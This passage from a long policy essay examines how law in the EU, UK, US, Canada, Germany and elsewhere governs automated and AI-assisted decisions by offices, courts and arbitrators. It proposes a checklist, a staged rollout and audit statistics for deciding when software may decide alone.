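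The evidence for having the supervisor decide before she sees the output is indirect. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people who received algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. This suggests that a person who has already committed to an answer is hard to sway. She may therefore also ignore the tool when it is right, unless the office makes sure she rereads the files where her answer and the tool's differ.

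Supervisors need the authority to override a tool, but that authority is not enough. Kentucky's judges had plenty of it, and Angelova and colleagues found that most judges used it badly. Albright's work implies that supervisors may also make little use of their authority if they will be blamed for every override but never for agreeing with the tool. An office could reduce that imbalance by asking for a short reason for every override and for a sample of approvals.

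Publishing override rates has the least evidence behind it as a way to improve decisions, though it requires few resources. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) recommended that the county clarify its override procedures and monitor how often officials use overrides and what effect they have. Outsiders need to know that effect, so a court that publishes its override rate should also report how many overrides proved right, how many planted errors its reviewers caught, and whether the overrides favoured some groups of defendants over others.

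## What the law requires now

The legal requirements for automated decisions usually depend on whether a person took part, and seldom on whether that person catches mistakes. They also depend on who is deciding. For example, a phone company in Vienna may sometimes let software reject a customer, but a judge in London must personally approve every AI output she uses in her judicial work.

### When a decision is solely automated

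The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has the broadest rule. Under Article 22, an organisation may not subject a person to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects for her or affects her to a similar degree. The rule covers refusing her a benefit, but normally not choosing which advertisement she sees. The GDPR protects people rather than companies, so a construction firm could not use Article 22 to resist an award made by software.

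Article 22 has three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

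A benefits office will usually need a law that authorises solely automated decisions, like Germany's rule on automated administrative acts. It has no contract with the claimant, and consent is a doubtful basis. The GDPR's recitals, which explain how to read its articles, treat consent as unreliable where one side is much more powerful, as a public authority is. A civil court that wanted software to give judgment would need legislation for much the same reasons. Criminal cases come under a separate 2016 EU directive, and its Article 11 also bans solely automated decisions unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention.

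Adding a person to the process does not always take a decision outside Article 22. European data protection regulators said in guidelines revised in 2018 that a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If a housing office refuses everyone whose risk score exceeds 7, and a clerk may only sign the letters, the clerk's signature does not take those refusals outside Article 22.

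The EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some suppliers of scores in its *SCHUFA* judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender then refused her the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the applicant would otherwise have no effective protection, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated, and the agency, which did know, would not be treated as having made a decision.

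A firm that sells outcome forecasts could face the same argument. If an insurer won't fund any tenant whose forecast chance of winning is below 40%, the forecast in effect determines who can afford to sue. The judgment concerned credit scores, so a court would still have to decide whether being refused funding affects a tenant as seriously as being refused a loan.

The Court of Justice did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score. It based its ruling on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. This finding is good evidence of reliance if the lender knows little else about the applicant, but weaker evidence if the lender would have refused most of the same people anyway. In the Wisconsin bail trial, for example, most of the agreement between the judges and the tool would have occurred even if the judges had not seen its recommendation.

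Britain has relaxed these rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Most organisations no longer need to fit an automated decision into one of the three exceptions. They may let software make a significant decision if they tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

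The older, stricter approach largely survives for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. Software may base a decision on such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and either a contract requires the decision or the law requires or authorises it. Vos's main example of a dispute that software could soon settle is a personal injury claim, and nearly all such claims depend on medical records. The British reform will therefore affect these claims less than it affects, for example, disputes about unpaid bills.

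The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. Michigan's claimants had to argue that MiDAS had denied them due process under the Constitution, and they could make that argument only because a public agency ran the system.

### What supervision and explanation must contain

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2024, regulates the tool as well as the decision. Annex III of the Act lists uses that it treats as high-risk. One is helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to the facts, and this extends to similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The treatment of a legal prediction tool therefore depends on who uses it and for what:

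| Tool and user | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Forecaster that helps a judge apply the law | High-risk |
| The same forecaster used by a party's lawyer | Not on the high-risk list |
| Software that drafts arbitration awards | High-risk if the award has legal effects for the parties |
| Learned model that assesses benefit claims for a public office | High-risk |
| Reoffending score based only on profiling or personality traits | Banned, unless it supports a human assessment already based on objective facts about a crime |
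| Software that removes names from judgments | Not high-risk |

The EU AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Its recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people, so Robodebt's division of annual income by 26 would probably have fallen outside it. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, so a European version of Robodebt could have breached it even if the Act did not apply.

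Article 6(3) also exempts a listed tool from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome. The exemption covers tools that perform a narrow procedural task, do preparatory work, improve work a person has finished, or check for departures from past decisions without replacing human review. Software that sorts the letters between a contractor and a customer by date would plausibly qualify. A tool that summarises the two sides' arguments is harder to classify. Its supplier may call the summary preparatory, but if it omits the customer's daily visits to the site, the arbitrator may never consider whether she had agreed to the extra work.

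The supplier assesses whether its own system qualifies for the exemption and must document that assessment, even though it has an interest in qualifying. Systems that profile people can never qualify, and these include most tools that score a person's risk of reoffending.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

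- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Article 26 adds that whoever uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes close to requiring a qualified supervisor, but neither article mentions time. An official with seven and a half minutes for each file might meet every listed requirement and still not have time to read the evidence. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest safeguard, and Article 14 does not require an office to measure how many errors its supervisors catch.

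Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output. A human on the loop, meaning an official who watches the system and can intervene, could satisfy it. The recitals are stricter about courts, where final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". But recitals only guide how a law is read and do not create duties on their own, so the Act is a less secure basis for a right to a human judge than it first appears.

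None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The ban on certain crime predictions has applied since February 2025.

Article 86 will give people a right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give a clear and meaningful account of the tool's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Since the right depends on the high-risk classification, people can probably make little use of it before December 2027. A benefits office might meet this duty by writing, "The system flagged your claim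 as doubtful, and our officer refused it because your payslips were missing." The claimant would know that a tool was involved and which document to find, but not why the tool flagged her claim.

The GDPR already requires more explanation for solely automated decisions than for other decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and she asked how the check worked. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every computing step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to show her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

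This comes close to requiring a faithful explanation. A developer would have trouble meeting the standard by using a separate argument program like Split Up's or by simply asking a language model for its reasons. The suggestion about different data also helps the loser contest the decision. If a tenant learns that the tool would have accepted her with €200 less in rent arrears, she can check whether the arrears figure is correct.

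Dun & Bradstreet, the company that ran the credit check, objected that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

However, the GDPR guarantees this information only where Article 22 applies. If a company puts a competent reviewer in charge, and the reviewer really considers each case, its decisions are no longer solely automated, and the customer may lose her clearest right to learn how the tool used her data. Once Article 86 applies, she may get an account of the tool's role instead. Human supervision can therefore leave her with a weaker explanation of the software, which makes sense only if the reviewer can give her better reasons of their own.

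### What a judge may delegate

*State v. Loomis*, decided by Wisconsin's Supreme Court in 2016, is still the leading American decision on risk scores in sentencing. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting and received six years in prison. The trial judge had seen a COMPAS report that rated Loomis a high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the software's developer kept the scoring method secret.

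The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use a score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider it when deciding whether a low-risk offender could be diverted from prison, whether a person could live safely under supervision, or what conditions to attach to probation. Even then, the score may not be the deciding factor, and the judge must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of it. The score must also come with written warnings, including that its method is secret, that no validation study for Wisconsin existed at the time of the ruling, and that there is evidence such scores may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders.

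The Wisconsin court accepted a tool that nobody in the courtroom could explain, because a judge could still give reasons for the sentence. This follows the argument for supervision, but the requirement to give reasons is hard to enforce, because a judge who raises a sentence after seeing a high score can justify it by the seriousness of the offence.

English judges now have a more general rule. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 9 October, commits the courts to adopting AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". It bars AI tools from determining the outcome of a case or displacing a judge's reasoning, and requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. A central steering group will control all development, piloting and use of AI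 tools. The statement comes from Sir Colin Birss, who is to succeed Vos as Master of the Rolls, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026).

In 2023 Birss became the first judge known to have used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment. He said he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one, and he took full responsibility for the text. That is a sound way to use a drafting tool, but only for judges who could have written the passage themselves.

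The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) gives judges more practical instructions. They must always read the underlying documents, even when software has summarised them. This limits the time a judge can save, but it also addresses the worry that she will notice only what a draft mentions. The guidance advises against using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots do not produce convincing reasoning. That objection could disappear as the software improves, whereas the position statement bans letting AI determine outcomes however good the software is.

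Under the same guidance, judges are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. A losing party may therefore never learn that the judge used AI, and so have no reason to ask whether the judge checked the output. In the Philippines, by contrast, a Supreme Court framework described in Daily Tribune's *May AI decide a court case?* (2026) requires disclosure of the tool, its purpose, the extent of its use and the degree of human control. It also forbids making AI output the "sole, primary or determinative basis" of a ruling. If the framework barred only "sole" reliance, a judge could add one sentence of her own to a machine's reasoning and claim to have complied.

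Other courts restrict different uses of AI. In September 2026, Quebec's courts jointly adopted guidelines that forbid judges from using generative AI to determine an outcome, assess credibility or formulate reasons. Judges may still use it to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*. New York's courts have an interim policy that treats AI as a supportive tool and allows only approved products, according to CADE's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use*.

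India's Gujarat High Court and Abu Dhabi's judicial authorities have taken nearly opposite approaches to the role of AI in a case. The Gujarat policy, which Deccan Herald's *Justice in the time of algorithms* discusses, prohibits AI for drafting orders or for sentencing but permits it for administration, research and support in drafting. The boundary between drafting and support in drafting is not obvious. According to the article, even using a language model to improve a judgment's wording can change its meaning, which might alter what the court has ordered.

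Abu Dhabi announced in July 2026 that it would use AI in court decision-making. *В ОАЭ запустят первый в мире судебный ИИ* (Erin, 2026) reports that the state news agency called the planned platform the first of its kind. The authorities expect it to make rulings faster and more consistent at various stages of a case, under "full human oversight and review", and plan to introduce it in phases over 18 months. Gujarat and Abu Dhabi both keep a person responsible for the ruling. In Gujarat the judge must write the order, while in Abu Dhabi she might review one that software has prepared, depending on how the platform works. The announcement gives no details of the review, and evidence from other courts suggests that those details will matter more than the promise of oversight.

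A judge who ignores such rules is unlikely to owe the losing party damages, at least in the United States. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a Nevada litigant claimed that a state judge had AI produce an entire decision in his case, and argued that she had therefore not acted as a judge. A federal court rejected this argument, according to *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026). Producing a decision in a pending case is a normal judicial act, so the judge was immune from being sued over it. The court did not decide whether she had used AI or whether such use would be lawful. The losing party can still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint, but either is difficult without knowing how the ruling was written.

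### What an arbitrator or lawyer may delegate

The Superior Court of Quebec gave the fullest judicial reasoning on delegation to AI when it annulled the Osman award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Osman and its association made two arguments, the first being that the 90-day clause was unlawful. The court rejected this, partly because Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar duty to give notice before claiming. Even if the arbitrator had misread the law, that alone would not have justified annulment, since a court may not review the merits of an award.

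The award's result was legally acceptable, but the award failed on the second argument, that the arbitrator had broken the agreed procedure by delegating part of his decision to AI. The parties had chosen him from a list of ten names and were entitled to expect him to decide the case. The court also relied on the value of writing reasons, since people often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. An arbitrator must also keep his deliberations secret, and public confidence depends on him doing the work himself. He may use research assistants, clerks and translators as long as he remains responsible for the reasoning.

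This directly rejects the results-based view, at least where the parties have chosen a particular person. A correct outcome could not make up for the arbitrator's failure to reach it himself. The health authority had cited Federal Court cases about Chinook, software used in immigration decisions. The Superior Court of Quebec replied that the challenges in those cases had failed because the evidence showed that an officer, not the software, had made the decision.

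According to Blakes, the arbitrator had cited an article that nobody could trace, four decisions that did not exist and a fifth that was irrelevant. Mondaq's *Delegating To AI* adds that the parties had not raised any of these authorities. It lists three factors that courts should consider before annulling an award over AI: the nature of the breach, whether it affected the integrity of the proceedings, and its effect on the award. A court might therefore uphold an award if the arbitrator used AI to tidy the prose or cited one false case on a minor point.

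The court inferred the delegation from the false citations. A reader comment beneath Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026) disputes that inference. It appears under the arbitrator's name, though nothing confirms who posted it. The commenter says he wrote the whole award alone and later added references that others had suggested, without formally checking them. If that is true, his fault was careless citation rather than delegation. A court could also miss a real delegation, because an arbitrator could let a better model decide the entire case without producing any false citations, and the losing party would then have little evidence.

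Because the Quebec court relied heavily on what the parties had agreed, parties who knowingly choose a process in which AI drafts the award, such as the AI Arbitrator, should find the award easier to defend. But their agreement may not be enough to replace the human arbitrator. France's Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator in a domestic case. England's Arbitration Act 1996 makes an arbitrator's authority personal and ends it when the arbitrator dies, so a court would have to stretch the English rule to apply it to a program.

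Lawyers have somewhat more freedom. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies its model rules of professional conduct to generative AI. It is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, a lawyer may not rely on AI alone to advise a client, negotiate a claim or do other work that requires her professional judgment. She must verify AI output as closely as the tool and the task require, and correct any false statement of law or fact she has made to a court.

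Under the opinion, a lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries against a sample of the original contracts and found them accurate need not necessarily check every contract in a larger set by hand. For 2,000 leases, she might read 100 and rely on the software for the remaining 1,900. However, she should consult the client when AI output will influence a significant decision, and the opinion gives the evaluation of likely litigation outcomes as an example. The client can then ask about the tool's record before he abandons a claim because of its forecast.

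England's Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, reached a similar position in a report of 29 October 2026. According to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026), it proposed no ban on AI and no general duty to disclose its use, but it wants witnesses of fact to certify that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements. Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* gives the example of an employee who asks an AI assistant to turn his notes about a failed software project into a polished account. The assistant might strengthen a causal claim without inventing anything. A forecaster or drafting tool that later used the statement would be relying on evidence that software had already altered.

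### Where a tool may decide alone

Few of these rules make permission to decide without a human depend on whether a tool can explain its decisions. The GDPR allows automated decisions on other grounds, then gives the people affected a right to information about them. A company that gave a poor explanation would break the law, but it would not have had to prove beforehand that its tool could give a good one. The bans on machine judgment also apply however well a tool explains its decisions. A pension calculator could not determine the outcome of a case in an English court even if it printed every rule it applied.

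When a court policy restricts AI until a condition is met, the condition usually concerns control over the software. iAfrica's *Morocco's Judiciary Issues AI Rules* reports that Morocco's Supreme Council of the Judiciary has limited judges to preparatory uses of commercial AI until an official system is ready. The council wants that system to run on a secure national database, but even then AI must keep to a supporting role.

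France comes closest to requiring that software's decisions be explainable before it may decide without a human. Article 47 of its 1978 data protection law, as amended, lets public bodies automate some individual decisions only if they control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it treated her case. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council inferred from this duty that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the administration's approval cannot be the sole basis of such a decision. A neural network with fixed weights doesn't revise its rules in this sense, but an office that could not explain how the network had treated a particular applicant would still break the law. Software may not be the sole basis for deciding administrative appeals, so a dissatisfied applicant can still take her case to a person.

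| Who decides, and where | May a tool decide alone? | Must it be explainable first? |
|---|---|---|
| Company, EU | Yes, if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents | No, but the person can ask for an explanation |
| Public office, EU | Usually only if a law authorises it | Yes in France; not under the GDPR itself |
| Company or public office, UK | Yes, with safeguards, but stricter rules cover sensitive data | No, but the person must receive information about the decision |
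| Judge, England, Quebec, Gujarat or the Philippines | No | Explanation would not lift the ban |
| Sentencing judge, Wisconsin | No | No, even for a score the judge consults |
| Judge, Abu Dhabi | No, under the announced plan | Not stated |
| Arbitrator, Quebec | No, unless perhaps the parties agree | Not decided |
| Lawyer, United States | Not for work that needs professional judgment | No, but the lawyer must verify its output |

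## Criteria for letting a tool decide alone

Most of these laws depend on who decides and in what setting. Canada's federal rules depend instead on how much harm a decision could do, and German administrative law depends on how much choice the official has. Both already let software make some decisions alone, so they are a useful start for a checklist.

### Canada's impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers administrative decisions by federal departments, such as whether to grant a permit or a benefit. It sorts automated systems into four levels. In its 2023 version, the levels worked like this:

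| Level | Likely impact | How lasting | Must a person make the final decision? | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Brief and reversible | No | Nobody |
| II | Moderate | Short-term and probably reversible | No | Nobody |
| III | High | Ongoing and difficult to reverse | Yes | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high | Permanent | Yes | The Treasury Board |

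A mistaken refusal of a camping permit might belong at Level I, since the applicant can apply again the next day. A decision to deport someone probably belongs at Level III or IV.

The government amended the directive in June 2025 to improve testing and make senior officials more accountable, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the dividing line between Levels II and III. Under the draft, people would check the quality of Level I and II systems and be able to override them. Departments would record complaints and overrides, use them to find faults, and offer quick, effective and accessible appeals. Outside experts must review any system at Level II or above, according to a Government of Canada guide (2025).

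A department determines a system's level with the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire whose 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% puts the system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II and up to 75% at Level III. Because the points are added together, low scores elsewhere can offset a very serious harm. The questions about the decision and its impact are worth only 60 points, or 36% of the total, so a system with the worst possible answers to all of them and no other points would still be at Level II, where software may decide alone. This is unlikely in practice, because a system that can ruin someone's life usually also gets points for handling sensitive data.

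Safeguards can also lower the level. If a department earns at least 80% of the 77 points available for safeguards, its risk score drops by 15%. A system with 95 risk points (56%) would drop to about 81 points (48%), moving it from Level III to Level II, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision. Officials who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so software can look safer than it is when the department knows little about it.

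The directive applies to rule-based programs as well as machine learning, but the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* exempts software that only performs a calculation or applies a straightforward legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. The exemption makes sense for an age check, though Robodebt's averaging also looked like simple arithmetic.

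### Germany's exclusion of discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An official has discretion when the law says she may do something, such as waive a late fee. She has a margin of assessment when the law leaves it largely to her to judge whether a case meets a vague condition, such as suitability for a post.

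German broadcasters may issue fully automated decisions about the broadcasting fee if neither discretion nor a margin of assessment is involved, according to Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*. Tax and social security law instead allow automation unless something about the case gives an official reason to handle it, as Guckelberger (2024) explains in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*. For example, an official might handle a tax return because the taxpayer added a note about an unusual expense, while ordinary returns are processed automatically.

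The criteria in Section 35a do not include the harm a wrong decision could cause. A law could authorise software to stop a disabled man's benefit whenever he misses a fixed deadline. This would meet the criteria because the decision involves no discretion, but if the software misread a date, the man could be left without money for food. The section also bars software from making harmless discretionary decisions, such as waiving a €5 late fee for everyone who asks for the first time. An office could argue that it exercised its discretion when it adopted that policy. This argument is good for people who get the waiver but poor for a man who is refused a second one after a month in hospital, because the office did not consider his situation when it adopted the policy.

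### Three questions about the task

Kannai and colleagues offered a finer classification in 2007, which Zeleznikow summarises. They asked three questions about a legal task:

- Do we know all the issues that can arise?
- Can we measure the relevant facts, and do we know how they combine?
- Is the result all-or-nothing, or are there many possible results?

Most welfare benefits do well on the second question because known rules determine who qualifies. English sentencing in the 1980s and 1990s did not, because guidelines listed the issues a judge should consider but gave no method for combining them. Child welfare cases have few rules, if any, and almost endless possible results.

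The third question is how serious a mistake could be. An Australian tribunal either grants or refuses refugee status, and someone Australia wrongly sends back may face execution. A family court judge dividing a couple's property has about 13 possible results, so a mistake is more likely to be a matter of degree. But some all-or-nothing decisions do little harm when they are wrong, such as a library's refusal to issue a card.

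Kannai and colleagues studied which software suits which task, rather than when it may decide alone. They recommended rule-based programs where the issues and rules are known. They thought machine learning works best where the issues are known but the way to combine them is not, many results are possible, and there are plenty of ordinary past cases to learn from. Those are largely the decisions that section 35a reserves for people, so a task can suit machine learning and still be a bad candidate for letting software decide alone.

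### A checklist of ten criteria

The checklist below combines questions about the task, the software and the office that uses it.

| Criterion | What the office should show | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Little discretion | Once the facts are clear, the law settles the result | People whose unusual circumstances deserve attention |
| Limited, reversible harm | A later correction restores nearly everything the person lost | People from losses that money cannot repair |
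| Errors that favour the individual | In doubtful cases, the tool grants the request or passes it to a person | People who cannot easily defend themselves |
| Accuracy on later cases | The tool does at least as well as the present process on cases that arose after its training | Everyone, from software that only fits old data |
| Adequate explanation | Each refusal comes with its actual and complete grounds | The loser's chance to contest the result |
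| Consent where needed | The parties agree after the dispute arises and know what they are choosing | Any right to a human judge |
| Easy appeal to a person | Someone will decide the case afresh, at no charge | People whose cases the tool gets wrong |
| Audit | People regularly check a random sample against the evidence | People who never appeal |
| A named person responsible | One official answers for the results and can stop the tool | The public's ability to hold someone to account |
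| A trigger for withdrawal | The office sets in advance an error rate at which the tool stops | People whose cases come next |

An office should not add these criteria up like points in the Canadian questionnaire. A tool with excellent audit results and clear explanations is still unfit to decide alone if its mistakes put people in prison. But some criteria have substitutes. An office that cannot make errors favour one side of a private dispute can instead delay the result until both sides have had a chance to ask for a person to decide.

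Each safeguard must do more when more is at stake. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, asks for more formal and robust human oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low (EDPS, 2026). Similarly, one line can be enough to explain a small fee, but an explanation for refusing someone housing should pass all four tests, from faithfulness to helping a supervisor notice mistakes.

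A public office can most easily make errors favour the individual when it is giving people something. Austria already pays family allowance without an application, and a draft law on the Austrian Parliament's website would give such automatic procedures a general legal basis. The government has since introduced it as a bill, the Bundeskanzleramt's *AVG-Novelle Digitale Verwaltung* (2026). If software pays a family €100 too much, the family is better off only if the office does not demand the money back three years later. An office that wants to count overpayments as errors in the individual's favour should therefore limit how long it can reclaim them.

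In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) proposes a strict version of this criterion for humanitarian aid. Software may build a queue of households for people to review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". The rule works well if reviewers reach the end of the queue. But if there is money for 300 households and 1,000 are waiting, the software in effect rejects most of those it places near the bottom. To find a needy family in 900th place, reviewers would have to examine a sample from the whole queue. Nowak trained the model only on an invented population. In three of four real household surveys, its scores agreed fairly well with a standard measure of food consumption. However, that measure was one of the inputs to the scores, so the model's accuracy with real families is still unknown.

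An office also needs records before it can audit anything. *Human review*, from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, recommends logging each time a reviewer challenges or overrides a decision, along with what they considered. It also recommends testing the review process on a sample of decisions.

### Where the three views disagree

All three views on human control can accept five of these criteria: accuracy on later cases, an easy appeal, audit, a responsible official and a trigger for withdrawing the tool. They may do so for different reasons. Someone who judges tools by results needs an audit to know the results, while someone who wants explanations needs one to check whether the explanations are true. Vos and others who defend human judges would accept a responsible official, but not as a replacement for a judge, because the official has not thought about the individual case.

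The remaining five are in dispute:

| Criterion | Supervision until the tool can explain itself | A human judge unless the parties agree otherwise | Judging tools by their results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little discretion | Unnecessary if the tool can justify its choice | Important in court, less so if the parties agree | Necessary where nobody can measure a good result |
| Limited, reversible harm | Sensible, but not part of the argument | Important, because nobody can correct the last court | Affects how much an error counts, but sets no upper limit |
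| Errors that favour the individual | Does not replace reasons | Does not replace consent | Acceptable if the extra errors cost less than those they prevent |
| Adequate explanation | Essential | Useful, but never enough | Useful if it improves decisions |
| Consent | Unnecessary | Essential, along with legislation for courts | Unnecessary |

These disputes matter much less for a pension calculation than for a trial. The calculation involves almost no discretion, a rule-based program can explain it, and Vos accepts automated benefit decisions that a court can review. So an office can often agree on how to handle a simple calculation before anyone settles which view is right.

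### Extending a tool's authority in stages

No office should move straight from a supplier's demonstration to autonomous decisions. It can let the tool do more as evidence accumulates:

1. **Silent trial.** The tool decides real cases, but the officials who decide them never see its answers. Nobody is affected.
2. **Approval of every case.** An official reaches her own answer, sees the tool's, and approves or changes the result.
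3. **Sampled review.** The tool's favourable decisions wait in a daily batch. An official decides a random sample afresh and releases the batch if she finds no serious error. Refusals still go to a person.
4. **Autonomous favourable decisions.** Approvals take effect at once, and auditors check a sample later. A person still decides every case that the tool would refuse.

Suppose a benefits office runs a silent trial on 2,000 claims, and the tool disagrees with officials on 100 of them. If the office assumes the officials are right, it will count all 100 as errors by the tool. A panel that rereads the files might find that the tool was right in 60. The panel should also reread some of the 1,900 claims where the tool and the officials agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

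The Canadian guide treats a trial that affects nobody as research, which the directive does not cover, but it applies the directive to a pilot as soon as the outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. This boundary is sensible because it lets a department test a poor tool privately and learn from the failure, while preventing it from avoiding the rules by calling its first real decisions a pilot.

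In the last stage, if the official who handles refusals receives only files that the tool marked for refusal, she knows its answer before she opens them. To avoid this, the office could mix in files that the tool would have approved, without telling her which are which. If she refuses many of those as well, the office should find out whether she or the tool is wrong.

Each stage tests one version of the software on one group of people. Government of Canada guidance requires departments to treat a system as new if they upgrade its analytical capabilities or apply it to a different group of clients, but not if they install a security patch. An office that replaces the language model behind its tool should therefore return to the silent trial. Models differed widely in Posner and Saran's experiment, so a good record with the old model is not enough evidence that the new one will perform well.

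### Tenancy deposits

A hypothetical scheme handles 30,000 disputes a year over deposits of about $900 and holds the money until each dispute ends. The landlord must meet the same three conditions as in the earlier burnt-carpet example. A person should decide the 10,000 disputes about ordinary wear, because they require judgement. The documents should settle the other 20,000. For example, the landlord may have sent his list of deductions on day 41, past the 30-day limit, or the move-in report may already mention the burn in the carpet.

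Those 20,000 disputes meet most of the criteria. They involve little discretion, and a rule trace can list every finding. The harm is limited, though even a month's delay may hurt a tenant who needs the $900 for her next home. The scheme can ask both sides for consent once the dispute has arisen. If a court ran the scheme, Vos would also want legislation.

The tool cannot favour the individual, because no decision favours both the tenant and the landlord, and a mistake that benefits the tenant harms the landlord. Instead, the scheme could hold the money for another 28 days after the tool's decision and let either side ask a person to decide the case afresh, free of charge, during that time.

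The scheme then has to show that the tool is accurate. Suppose experts recheck 300 randomly chosen cases from the silent trial and find no serious error. As with Volokh's blind test, a sample of 300 still has about a 5% chance of missing an error that occurs in 1% of cases. More generally, the highest error rate p that a clean sample of n cases leaves open, at the usual 95% confidence level, comes from

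(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 300 cases, the upper limit on the serious error rate is 1%, which means up to about 200 serious errors in 20,000 disputes a year. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the sample cannot show that.

If there are 200 errors and 5% of the people harmed appeal successfully, the scheme will correct 10 errors and leave 190. Up to $171,000 a year would go to the wrong people. The scheme's records would show 10 successful appeals in 20,000 cases, an apparent error rate of 0.05%.

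The 1% limit also assumes that the experts notice every serious error. If they notice only 60% and find none in a sample of 300, the true rate could still be about 1.7%, or some 330 errors a year. The sample protects small groups even less. If one tenant in 20 submits documents in a foreign language, it will contain about 15 such cases. Even if none of those 15 has an error, the error rate for those tenants could still be about 18%. The scheme should therefore include a separate, larger sample of their cases.

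A random audit after launch would find errors that nobody appeals. Suppose the tool makes 200 errors in 20,000 decisions, and auditors recheck 1,000 of those decisions.

| | Appeals alone | Appeals and a random audit |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the scheme finds | 10 | About 20 |
| Error rate it would infer | 0.05% | About 1% |
| Errors that remain | 190 | About 180 |

The audit corrects few errors directly, but it lets the scheme learn the real error rate and look for a cause. If seven of the ten errors the auditors find involve handwritten dates, the same fault may have caused about 140 of the 200. A person could then redo every case with a handwritten date, which would leave fewer than 60 errors. At half an hour per case, the audit takes 500 hours, while people would need 10,000 hours to decide all 20,000 disputes.

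The scheme can also use the audit to decide when to withdraw the tool. If it accepts an error rate of 1%, it should expect about 10 errors in an audit of 1,000 cases, but sometimes a few more by chance. It could stop the tool at 17 errors. A tool with a true error rate of 1% would reach that number in only about one audit in 40, while a tool with a rate of 3% would almost always reach it. The scheme should choose the number before the launch, because a manager who has already dismissed her adjudicators will be tempted to explain away the extra errors.

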